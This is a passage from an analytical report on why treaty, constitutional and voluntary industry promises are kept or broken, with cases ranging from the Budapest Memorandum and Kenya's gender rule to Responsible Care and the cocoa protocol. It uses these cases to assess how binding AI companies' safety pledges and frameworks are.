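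Ukraine had asked for security guarantees. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances", because they used "guarantee" for the kind of military commitment the United States had made to its NATO allies. The memorandum required the signatories to seek immediate help from the Security Council only if an attack or threat involved nuclear weapons. On any other question about the promises, they had to consult one another.

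Russia broke its promise in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against Ukraine when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Russian officials have argued that their country promised only not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, but the memorandum contains a separate promise not to use force at all.

The American and British record is harder to judge. Both governments sought consultations in 2014, which Russia's foreign minister declined to join. They imposed sanctions and later sent large quantities of weapons, though the memorandum required neither. They complied with the English text, but many Ukrainians had understood the memorandum to offer more, and the Ukrainian text uses a word that also means "guarantees".

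The Budapest Memorandum is the only treaty case here whose legal status is seriously disputed. American officials have treated its assurances as political, while Ukraine registered it with the UN as a treaty. Its legal status makes little difference for Russia, because the UN Charter already prohibited the invasion.

The United States was unwilling to give a guarantee in 1994, though one might have deterred Russia. The realistic alternative to "assurances" may therefore have been a weaker promise or none. The word probably reflected the Americans' reluctance to do more than it caused that reluctance.

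### Intelsat settles its terms

Countries do sometimes complete an agreement they have left unfinished. In August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries created Intelsat to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The Americans had the technology and wanted to start quickly, but European governments feared permanent American control. The countries therefore signed interim agreements, which gave Comsat, an American company, 61 per cent of the initial investment shares and made it the manager.

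The interim agreements required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent terms by 1 January 1969. The US government then had three months to call a conference, and the members would aim to have the new terms in force by the start of 1970.

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Members completed the definitive agreements in 1971, and they took effect in February 1973, three years after the target. No member could now cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, and Comsat would gradually lose its role as manager.

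| Promise | Date in the text | If the parties did not agree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43: agree on forces for the UN | "As soon as possible" | Permanent members could still act together or in coalitions | No agreement |
| Article 109(3): consider a review conference | Tenth Assembly session (1955) | The Charter stayed as it was | Considered, but never held |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI: negotiate on disarmament | "At an early date" | Nuclear powers kept their weapons | Arsenals grew, then shrank; no disarmament treaty |
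| Budapest: consult if questions arise | None | Each country chose its own response | Russia refused to consult and later invaded |
| Intelsat: replace the interim terms | Recommendations by 1969, new terms by 1970 | The interim terms continued | New terms agreed in 1971, in force in 1973 |

Giving the committee and the US government each a deadline helped start Intelsat's talks. But the deadlines can't explain why the talks succeeded, because the Military Staff Committee also met its deadline and the Council still failed to agree.

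What would have happened without a new agreement doesn't explain it either. Intelsat's interim terms had no expiry date, so the United States could have kept its majority by stalling, much as the nuclear powers could keep their weapons.

The members' interests differed most from those in the other cases. An international call needs a ground station at each end, so Comsat could not build a worldwide business without foreign partners. If the United States had refused to share control, those partners might have put more money into their own satellites. The members were also arguing largely about shares and votes, which are easy to compromise on. The Soviet Union, the rival most likely to block a deal, had stayed out.

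Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms until everyone can accept them. Intelsat, which had more than 60 members by 1969, is an exception. Compatible interests may matter more than a small membership, although five cases picked for their contrasts can only suggest this.

### AI promises in the same forms

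The Seoul ministers' plan to work out danger thresholds resembles Article 43, because governments could carry on as before after the plan lapsed. xAI's draft safety framework was more like Intelsat's interim terms, because it had a date for its replacement. But xAI could keep selling its models while the draft's limits were still blank.

Anthropic has promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. The date is exact, but the company can keep the promise with a document that commits it to very little, just as the General Assembly kept its promise under Article 109(3) by discussing a conference.

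AI company leaders who say they would slow down if their rivals did too are in a similar position to the nuclear powers under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any of them can claim to be seeking an agreement, and outsiders will find it hard to prove otherwise. Companies could make such a promise firmer by accepting limits that stay in place until talks succeed. For example, several could agree not to train models above a certain size until they had settled on common safety thresholds, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to finish the talks. This would work only if every close competitor joined.

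Google's Pentagon contract says its AI "is not intended for" certain uses, but that wording does not commit Google to act if those uses occur. In this respect, it resembles the American and British assurances to Ukraine.

Companies have less excuse than these comparisons suggest. The Security Council needed five great powers to agree before it could carry out Article 43, but a company can set its own danger threshold without anyone else's consent, so it can't blame deadlocked negotiations if it fails to set one.

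Companies can also delete their promises, whereas critics can still cite Article 43 after eight decades, and Levin thinks it is probably still legally in force. But a state attorney general can take a company to court far more easily than the Marshall Islands could sue Britain.

Delay is also more harmful in AI. Intelsat's members could be three years late because their satellites carried calls just as well under the interim terms. A company that takes three years to decide when a model is too dangerous may release several generations of models in the meantime.

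## Constitutional promises that legislatures did not carry out

Constitutional promises are formally stronger than most treaty promises because courts in many countries can strike down laws that violate the constitution. But a constitution's drafters leave much of the work to other people, often after an election has changed who governs. A later legislature may have to create regional governments that its opponents would run, or change an election system that favours its own members. AI companies face a similar problem when one chief executive signs a pledge and a successor has to carry it out.

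### Rights on paper and in practice

In "Sham Constitutions" (2013), the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that constitutions promise with those that governments uphold. Law had summarised the study in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). It covered personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and social and group rights. Countries scored worst if they promised many rights and upheld few. Sudan had the worst score, followed closely by Zimbabwe. Uganda, despite a bad record, was not among the worst 25.

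A government that promises little can't score very badly on this measure, however it behaves. China's constitution was among the 25 worst shams in 1986. By 2006 it was instead among the 25 weakest constitutions, which neither promise nor deliver much, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*. The change is therefore poor evidence that China's citizens had become freer.

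In a 2018 interview with the University of Virginia, Versteeg said that only 12.3 per cent of countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. The figure is 22.9 per cent for countries that promise fair trials and 26.7 per cent for those that promise freedom of expression. She also cited data suggesting that 40 of the world's 107 democracies engaged in torture frequently in 2011 and another 41 did so occasionally.

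Full compliance is a strict test, because a country whose police occasionally torture prisoners fails it along with one whose police do so every day. A low pass rate also doesn't show that the bans have no effect, since there might be more torture without them.

*The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, by Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, has the broadest data, covering 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. They found more compliance in democracies and under constitutions that allow a head of state or government to be dismissed for violating them. Countries that adopted such a clause may already have had politicians who respected rules, so the clause may not have caused the higher compliance.

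### Rights with an organisation behind them

Some constitutional rights seem to make a difference. In *How constitutional rights matter*, Chilton and Versteeg (2020) combined worldwide statistics with surveys in Turkey and the United States and case studies of five countries. They found better outcomes where constitutions protected the right to unionise, the right to form political parties and freedom of religion. They found no such link for free speech, freedom of movement, education, healthcare or the ban on torture.

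Chilton and Versteeg explain in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell* that a government controls the police and the army, so it will respect an inconvenient right only if violating it would damage the government politically. For that to happen, citizens must first agree that the government has violated the right, which is hard when they disagree about, say, which limits on speech are acceptable. Then enough of them must act together, although each would be safer staying at home.

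A protest may need 10,000 people to succeed, and nobody wants to be one of only 50 who come. Strangers have no good way to reassure one another that enough people will join. A union with 15,000 members can tell them that the government has broken the constitution, set a date and assure them that others will come. Unions, parties and churches were founded for other purposes, but they have a reason to resist government restrictions that threaten their ordinary work. People can speak freely without joining an organization, so free speech has fewer such defenders.

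Russia illustrates the difference. Many religious groups emerged there after the Soviet Union fell, and they resisted repeated attempts to restrict the smaller ones. Versteeg told the University of Virginia that free speech declined almost immediately, whereas the government passed comprehensive restrictions on religious groups only in 2016. The groups delayed these restrictions but did not prevent them, and Chilton and Versteeg therefore compare constitutional rights to speed bumps.

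The statistics could have another explanation. Countries with powerful unions may be more likely to put union rights in their constitutions, and those unions might have protected themselves anyway. An earlier test by Chilton and Versteeg reached the same result using several statistical methods on data from 186 countries, but researchers cannot randomly assign constitutions to countries. *Empirical constitutional studies*, a largely admiring review of the book, lists isolating causes and counting violations among the main difficulties of this research.

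A government can also avoid an obvious violation. Versteeg's examples include presidents in Russia and Mexico who curbed criticism by buying up airtime or whole broadcasters. They hadn't banned anything, so citizens found it harder to agree that the government had violated the constitution. Companies can likewise reinterpret a vague safety pledge, which makes it harder for people to agree that they have broken it.

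### Leaving the details to a later law

Many constitutional promises are incomplete when they come into force. Drafters promise that citizens may vote, or that the state will compensate owners for land it takes, but leave the terms to be settled later "by law". Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, checked 981 national constitutions written since 1789 for clauses that left any of 120 matters to legislators. They found at least one in 577 constitutions (59 per cent), which had almost four on average. The most common subject was who qualifies for citizenship.

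Ginsburg and Dixon give two main reasons for postponing a decision. One is that agreement can be hard to reach. In Kenya, opponents and supporters of abortion rights both wanted rules on abortion but disagreed completely about what they should be. The drafters of the 2010 constitution included a rule anyway, and the resulting dispute nearly led to the defeat of the whole document. The other reason is that a wrong decision is harder to correct in a constitution than in an ordinary law. A judge's retirement age or a legislator's salary, for example, will be out of date after decades of longer lives and inflation.

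Postponement also seems to help constitutions survive. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional "by law" clause was associated with about a 5 per cent lower risk of replacement. They found no such link for vague wording. They think one reason is that a vague clause usually leaves the matter to judges, while a "by law" clause gives it to a legislature that can respond to new information. A clause that names the legislature also makes it clearer who is responsible if no law is passed.

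When a constitution leaves a matter to later legislation, the legislature may never act. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed political parties, but the law they needed never came into force, and a coup ended the constitutional system in 1973. Iraq's drafters worked to a tight timetable and left the sharing of oil revenue to a future parliament, which had still not passed a national oil law when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote. Nepal's 1990 constitution contained a right to information, but legislation to implement it took 17 years, according to Ghai (2026) in *Kenya's constitution and the unfinished gender rule debate*.

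Ginsburg and Dixon suggest writing temporary rules that apply until the legislature acts. Australia's founders did this for federal elections in 1901. Parliament replaced one set of temporary rules after a year and another only after 17 years. Elections went ahead throughout because the temporary rules still applied, though having them may also have made Parliament slower to replace them.

### Italy's regions

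Italy's constitution, in force from January 1948, divided the country into regions with elected councils and required council elections within a year, but most regions did not hold them until June 1970.

The Christian Democrats had favoured regional government while the constitution was being drafted, and the Communists had been wary of it. After the Christian Democrats won the 1948 election, the two parties switched positions. The Communists were strong in central Italy and would probably govern several regions there, so the ruling party now stood to lose by keeping its promise. Parliament passed ordinary laws to postpone the regional elections, then missed the new date too. Nobody could challenge this in the Constitutional Court during the constitution's first eight years, because Parliament had also been slow to set up the court.

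Five Italian regions on the islands and borders were to have special powers, and four of them had elected councils by 1949. The assembly that drafted the constitution had itself approved those four regions' statutes. It also faced a separatist movement in Sicily and German speakers in the north who had Austria's support. The statute for the fifth region, Friuli-Venezia Giulia, was left to a later parliament, which did not pass it until 1963, partly because of a dispute with Yugoslavia over nearby Trieste.

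The ordinary regions had to wait for the governing coalition to change. The Socialists, who wanted regional government, joined the cabinet in 1963, and Parliament passed an election law for the regions in 1968. In the elections that followed, the left won control of Emilia-Romagna, Tuscany and Umbria, as the Christian Democrats had feared.

The Christian Democrats were quicker to act when they expected to benefit. The constitution also let voters repeal laws by referendum, but Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation until 1970. By then a law permitting divorce was about to pass, and the Christian Democrats wanted a way to overturn it. The referendum on divorce was held in 1974, and they lost.

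### The Fifteenth Amendment

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, prohibits the federal government and the states from denying citizens the vote because of their race. It gives Congress the power to enforce this ban but does not require Congress to use it.

Congress at first used its power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment. It passed laws against interference with Black voters, and federal prosecutors and troops enforced them in the South. The Supreme Court narrowed these laws in 1876, the last troops stopped protecting Republican state governments in 1877, and Congress repealed most of the remaining provisions in 1894. Southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests that did not mention race, but officials applied them mainly against Black citizens. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

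Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state that denied adult men the vote was to lose a proportionate share of its seats in the House of Representatives. Congress never applied this penalty. Doing so would have meant a fight with the Southern members whose seats were at stake, and the men who stood to gain had lost the vote and could no longer remove those members from office.

The right to sue did not guarantee Black citizens a remedy. In 1903, Jackson Giles, who had voted in Alabama for years, asked the Supreme Court to order the state to register him and thousands of others. The Court refused. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court order would achieve little if white Alabamians were determined to keep Black people from voting. He said relief had to come from the state's people or the political branches of government.

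Organisations eventually made the promise hard to ignore. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, won a series of voting cases, including one in 1944 against whites-only primary elections. Churches and civil rights groups organised the marches at Selma, Alabama, in 1965, and Congress passed the Voting Rights Act that August. The Act suspended literacy tests in places with a record of low turnout or registration, and let federal officials register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens who were registered to vote rose from about 7 per cent to about 60 per cent in two years.

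This fits Chilton and Versteeg's theory only partly, because voting is an individual right. Securing that right took decades of work by organisations built for other purposes, such as churches, and by one built specifically to defend civil rights. But the Fifteenth Amendment was still in the Constitution in 1965, and the Supreme Court relied on it a year later when it upheld the Voting Rights Act.

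### Kenya's schedule and its gender rule

Kenya's 2010 constitution lists laws that Parliament had to pass, with deadlines of up to five years. If Parliament misses a deadline, anyone may petition the High Court, which can order Parliament to pass the law by a new date. If Parliament misses that date too, the chief justice must advise the president to dissolve it, and the president must do so. Ghai recounts that a committee of MPs deleted this procedure from a draft and that the expert drafters put it back.

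It worked well at first. According to Ghai, members of Parliament were terrified of losing their seats early and passed almost all the required laws. They usually gave themselves the one-year extension that the constitution allows, and she thinks the rush sometimes lowered the quality of the laws.

They did not pass a law to carry out the rule that no more than two thirds of an elected body may be of the same gender. The experts had proposed to solve this in the constitution itself, with extra members from party lists to bring women up to a third of Parliament. The MPs' committee removed that as well. The constitution kept such a formula for county assemblies, so the outcomes can be compared:

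| Body | How the constitution applies the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| County assemblies | Parties fill extra seats after each election until the rule is met | Built into the make-up of each assembly |
| Senate | 18 seats reserved for women; the rest left to a later law | 31% women in 2020 |
| National Assembly | 47 seats reserved for women; the rest left to a later law | 22% women in 2020 |
| Cabinet | A general duty on the state | High Court found a violation in June 2026 |

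The figures for Parliament come from *How Kenya courted a constitutional crisis*, published in The Conversation. Women's share was 9.9 per cent before the new constitution, and most of the increase came from reserved seats. In the National Assembly, 76 of the 349 members (22 per cent) were women, and 47 of them held seats reserved for women. The constitution's drafters fulfilled part of the promise by reserving these seats, but Parliament did little to fulfil the rest.

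At least 12 bills on the subject have failed. In 2017 a judge ordered Parliament to pass a law within 60 days. But the only solution that MPs had widely accepted involved amending the constitution, and Parliament must wait 90 days before debating an amendment. In 2020 the chief justice, David Maraga, advised President Uhuru Kenyatta to dissolve Parliament. Kenyatta did not act, and several people challenged the advice in court. On 5 June 2026 five High Court judges quashed the advice (Walter 2026, *Court declares Maraga's advisory on Parliament dissolution unconstitutional*). Ghai explains that they did so because nobody had formally sent the 2017 order to Parliament.

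The judges held that the duty to pass the law carries over to later parliaments, and a new petition could still lead to a dissolution, according to The Standard's *MPs escape the sack over gender rule*. Ghai doubts that it will. A newly elected Parliament would have another five years to pass the law, and Kenya would then hold parliamentary and presidential elections in different years. She concludes that the procedure is effective as a threat "but not if actually carried out".

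The same threat produced the other laws partly because most of them did individual MPs little harm, whereas this one would make it harder for many of the men to keep their seats. MPs may also have taken the threat more seriously before anyone had tested it. The groups campaigning for the rule have had more success against the president, who can change his cabinet without a new law, although the National Assembly must approve new ministers. After the ruling on the cabinet, he had until 28 October 2026 to remedy the violation, according to the Katiba Institute (2026), a legal nonprofit that took part in the case.

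### Brazil's remedy for a missing law

Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws and 56 complementary laws to take full effect, by one count that Ginsburg and Dixon cite. No party has won a majority in Congress since then, and Ginsburg and Dixon attribute much of the delay in passing these laws to divisions in Congress. Their explanation is closer to that of Chayes and Chayes, who attributed many treaty violations to limited capacity, than to the idea that politicians were protecting themselves.

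Precise wording did not always make a promise enforceable. Brazil's constitution capped real interest rates at 12 per cent a year, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the cap had no force until Congress passed a law on the financial system. Congress never passed a law that put the cap into effect, and it removed the cap from the constitution in 2003.

The drafters had expected some of this and created a court action, the *mandado de injunção*, for people who cannot use a constitutional right because the law it depends on does not exist. For years the Supreme Court did little more than tell Congress that a law was missing, and Congress mostly ignored it. In 2007 the court went further in the case of public employees, whose constitutional right to strike depended on a law that Congress had failed to pass for 19 years. It ruled that the law on private-sector strikes would apply to them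 until Congress passed one.

In 2011 the same approach led Congress to act. The constitution entitled dismissed workers to a period of notice that grew with their length of service, but it set only a minimum of 30 days and gave no formula for the increase. In June the justices agreed that workers were entitled to more than the minimum and began discussing how much. Within four months Congress passed a formula, after 23 years without one. Employers had reason to prefer a limit negotiated in Congress to whatever the court might choose.

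The court's temporary rule on strikes, by contrast, has remained in use, and Congress has had less reason to replace it. A temporary rule protects the people who were promised something, but it speeds up legislation only if someone with influence in the legislature dislikes the rule.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI

Most AI commitments let the company carry on even if it never fills in the details. xAI's draft framework, for example, had "X%" where the limits should have been. OpenAI's April 2025 framework did better on this point because it required the company to halt development of a "critical" model until it had set a standard for safeguards. A temporary rule like this is useful because the company's own product teams would want it to end. xAI could similarly have put a strict provisional limit in place of each "X%". But a company can rewrite a temporary rule as easily as any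 other, much as Italy's parliament postponed the regional elections by ordinary law.

Fewer people can bring a complaint about a broken AI commitment than about an unpassed law in Kenya or Brazil. Any Kenyan can go to court when parliament fails to pass a law the constitution requires, and a Brazilian who can't exercise a constitutional right because a law is missing can ask the court to supply the rules. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties. OpenAI's superalignment team had nowhere to take its complaint that it hadn't received the computing power the company promised.

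Company leaders face the same conflict of interest as Kenya's MPs when they define the danger threshold that would stop their own product. Holden Karnofsky describes this conflict in his account of the pressure to find Anthropic's models safe. Kenya's county assemblies avoid it because the constitution's drafters set the formula before anyone held the seats. A company could likewise set a test and a limit before it trains the model they will apply to, and have an outside evaluator run the test.

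Pledges to pause also resemble Kenya's dissolution clause in that the consequence is so drastic that the people responsible for triggering it look for reasons not to. A smaller consequence, such as a 30-day delay for each missed safeguard, would restrain a company less on paper, but people inside and outside the company might expect it to happen.

Chilton and Versteeg's finding suggests that promises of access for outside evaluators will last longer than promises to pause. Evaluators need access to do their ordinary work, so they will notice and object if a company withdraws that access. A pause would protect the general public, who are as scattered as the potential victims of torture. But evaluators are much weaker than churches or unions, because they have few members to mobilise and often depend on the company's goodwill for the access they would be defending. OpenAI's superalignment team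 also had strong reason to defend its promised computing power, but it was part of the company, which could disband it.

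## Voluntary pledges in other industries

Most AI pledges are too recent to show how voluntary pledges turn out. Companies in other industries have made pledges whose deadlines passed years ago, and researchers have measured the outcomes of some of them.

### Climate targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The data came from the firms' own reports to CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' climate data. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a firm's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

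| Outcome | Firms | How the researchers identified it | Firms whose outcome made the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (60.8%) | The firm reported reaching its target | 48 |
| Failed | 88 (8.5%) | The firm still reported on the target in 2021 but had not reached it | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | The firm stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 0 |

The airline Finnair had a climate target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead. The pandemic explains few of the cases in which companies' targets disappeared, since only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

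The success rate is 88 per cent if the disappeared targets are ignored and 61 per cent if they are all counted as failures. Both figures are misleading, because some firms dropped a target to adopt a more ambitious one, while others would have missed theirs. Jiang and colleagues were able to check the disappeared targets that limited a firm's total emissions, and found that 63.2 per cent of those firms would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, the success rate was about 72 per cent. Disappeared targets should therefore be counted separately, especially as they are concentrated in certain industries. Only two energy firms officially failed, but about 39 per cent of the industry's firms let their targets disappear.

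Even when firms admitted missing their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet media sentiment and ratings had improved when firms announced their targets. Similarly, players in the Magdeburg experiment gave one another good grades for high pledges before anyone had contributed.

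In the earlier model, a company with a one-half chance of exposure would spend up to $5 million to keep its word. Only 3 of the 88 failed targets made the news. If that were the chance of exposure, the company would spend at most about $340,000.

When the press does report a missed target, the company may suffer for it. After such headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 per cent worse than expected over about two weeks, and FedEx's did 4.2 per cent worse. Both companies later received environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies are too few to show that the headlines were the cause. All three firms that the press covered had acknowledged the failure in their own reports, so coverage may be penalising firms that admit to missing their targets while overlooking those that stay silent.

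Disclosure laws did not solve this problem. Targets disappeared at 34 per cent of firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may drop a target rather than be seen to miss it, or that firms elsewhere may report success less accurately.

Newer climate targets seem to be holding up better. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) found that rollbacks "remain the exception". But many of these targets are for 2050, and a company loses little by keeping a target in place when it doesn't have to meet it for decades.

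### The chemical industry's code without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. Companies graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

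King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used emissions reports that US law required from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Members were dirtier than other firms when the programme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis, which controlled for permanent differences between firms. Its estimate relied only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

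The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have truthfully advertised large cuts. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme might also have helped non-members improve by drawing critics' attention to them, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate its effect. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately.

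Later estimates, which tried to correct for firms' choice to join, show a more mixed record. They suggest that from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants but cut its accidents by 69 per cent. Another method put the accident reduction at less than a quarter of that size, which would still be a real benefit. Members may have tried harder to prevent accidents because explosions are expensive and impossible to hide.

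The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King, citing a federal government report, later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise. The evidence on certification is less encouraging:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions.
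- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

One explanation is that the programme had come to add little to existing law. According to Quality Digest, only 25 per cent of it went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 per cent in 1988. Certifying that a company followed the programme therefore mostly meant confirming that it obeyed the law.

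### The car makers' promise on carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European car makers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Japanese and Korean associations promised the same for 2009. The European Commission said in *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if the European makers missed the target or made too little progress towards it.

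The results come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community’s integrated approach* (2010), in grams per kilometre:

| Makers | 2000 | 2003 | 2008 | 2009 | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 169.2 | 162.5 | 152.3 | 145.1 | 140 by 2008 |
| Japanese | 179.6 | 172.0 | 153.7 | 142.6 | 140 by 2009 |
| Korean | 184.2 | 178.7 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 140 by 2009 |

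European car makers missed their voluntary CO2 target by 12 grams per kilometre. Japanese and Korean makers started further behind but missed theirs by less than 3 grams, helped by the recession, which changed what people bought.

The promise's interim target was too easy to show whether the European makers were on schedule. They were to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003, but they were already in that range in 2000. Steady progress from there to the final target of 140 grams would have required about 158 grams in 2003, so the makers were behind schedule even though they beat the interim target.

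The promise was also collective, so no company had its own target. A maker of heavy cars could hope that makers of small ones would bring the average down. In IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), Amanda Sauer of the World Resources Institute complained that "nobody knows what the auto companies are planning to do" to reach the target.

The EU carried out its threat with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), which set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It gave each manufacturer a target based on the weight of its cars and charged those that exceeded it. According to Gardner Business Media's *Most European Carmakers Met 2015 CO2 Targets*, new cars averaged 119.5 grams in 2015, and only Aston Martin and Ferrari faced fines.

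Official emissions fell by about 1 per cent a year in the early 2000s and later by about 4 per cent a year. *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) calls the binding targets a direct cause of the faster decline. But Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) credits record oil prices and new car taxes, as well as the coming regulation, for the fuel-saving models that makers introduced in 2008.

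Much of the improvement appeared only in official tests. Cars emitted 8 per cent more on the road than in those tests in 2001, and 38 per cent more in 2014, according to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*, a summary of work by the International Council on Clean Transportation. Official emissions fell by 28 per cent over those years, from 170 to 123 grams. Adding the gap shows that emissions on the road fell by only 8 per cent, from about 184 to about 170 grams. The law made companies meet the target in tests without making their cars much cleaner on the road.

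The threat of a law was also weaker than it sounds. The law took full effect seven years after the carmakers' deadline and required them to reach an average of 130 grams, although the EU had originally wanted 120 by 2010 at the latest. Companies have only a modest reason to keep a promise if they expect that breaking it will lead to a slow and lenient law.

### The chocolate industry's moving deadlines

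In 2001 American lawmakers were considering requiring "slave-free" labels on chocolate. The industry instead signed the Harkin–Engel Protocol, named after Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel, and promised to work towards ending the worst forms of child labour on West African cocoa farms. A speech in the Congressional Record (2002) praised the arrangement for its "firm, prescribed deadlines".

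| Promise made | Deadline | What the text promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | July 2005 | A system for certifying how cocoa is grown | Missed and extended |
| 2005 | July 2008 | Certification covering half of the cocoa-farming sector in Ivory Coast and Ghana | Extended again |
| 2010 | 2020 | A 70 per cent cut in the worst forms of child labour in the two countries | Missed |

In 2020 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a survey funded by the US Department of Labor. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), the share of children in farming households in the cocoa-growing areas who did child labour rose from 31 per cent in 2008 to 45 per cent in 2019. A 70 per cent cut from the 2008 level would have left about 9 per cent. ConfectioneryNews' *NORC final report released* (2020) put the number of child labourers at 1.56 million, 95 per cent of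 whom did hazardous work, such as using machetes or pesticides.

Despite these figures, the protocol may have had some effect, since the increase might have been larger without the industry's programmes. Cocoa production grew by 14 per cent between the 2013 and 2018 seasons, while the rate of child labour in each country stayed roughly stable, according to PAEPARD (2020). Kakaoplattform's *NORC Report Information* reports that the rate was levelling off in the areas with the most cocoa but rising in the others, and that more children were going to school.

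Measurement was also harder than for cars. NORC changed its methods, so its count of children was not comparable with the first survey's. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Child labour increases over the decade on cocoa farms* (2020) reports that a draft had put the number above two million and that Ghana's cocoa regulator rejected the draft's findings.

The wording became more precise over time, from a certification system to a percentage and a year, but less clear about who was responsible. The *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* promised the 70 per cent cut "in aggregate through joint efforts by key stakeholders", a group that included governments as well as companies. No company was assigned its own share of the cut, so none could be judged to have missed it.

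The threat of a law had also faded. European officials kept their threat in writing and eventually acted on it, whereas the American lawmakers gave up the labelling proposal at the start. When the first deadline passed, Harkin, Engel and the industry issued the *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* (2005), under the heading "Protocol Work Continues". The two lawmakers had helped write the promise, so pressing for a law would have meant admitting that their own agreement was failing.

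### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects their plants and privately presses the weaker ones to improve. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

INPO had advantages that Responsible Care lacked. It had fewer members, and those members had less reason to cut corners to compete with one another because governments regulated the electricity market. It could also call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees described as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

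It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every American nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Government regulation may have contributed as much as the voluntary programme.

### What AI developers have in common with these industries

According to King's later article, effective programmes have two features: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks on compliance. The nuclear case suggests that having few firms also helps, and the car and cocoa cases suggest that having an output outsiders can measure helps too.

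| Industry | Threat of law | Outside checks | Number of firms | Measurable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Strong: the regulator could close a plant | Inspections by INPO and the regulator | Few | Partly: serious accidents are rare |
| European cars | Real but slow | Official emissions tests | Few | Yes, though the tests were misleading |
| Chemicals | Weak for any one member | None until 2005 | 130 to 160 members | Yes: toxic emissions |
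| Cocoa | Faded after 2001 | Occasional surveys | Few large buyers, but many farms | Poorly |
| Advanced AI | Real for some promises | Growing, mostly by invitation | Few leaders, in close competition | Only for some promises |

AI companies face a more credible threat of law than chocolate makers did, now that California's SB 53 is in force. But the threat is weaker than the one nuclear operators face, because the law's fines would hurt a large company much less than an order to close a plant.

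Outside checks on AI companies are improving. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could become something like INPO's inspectors if they could report a bad assessment to a regulator, but they will be closer to Responsible Care's certifiers if they can only advise the company.

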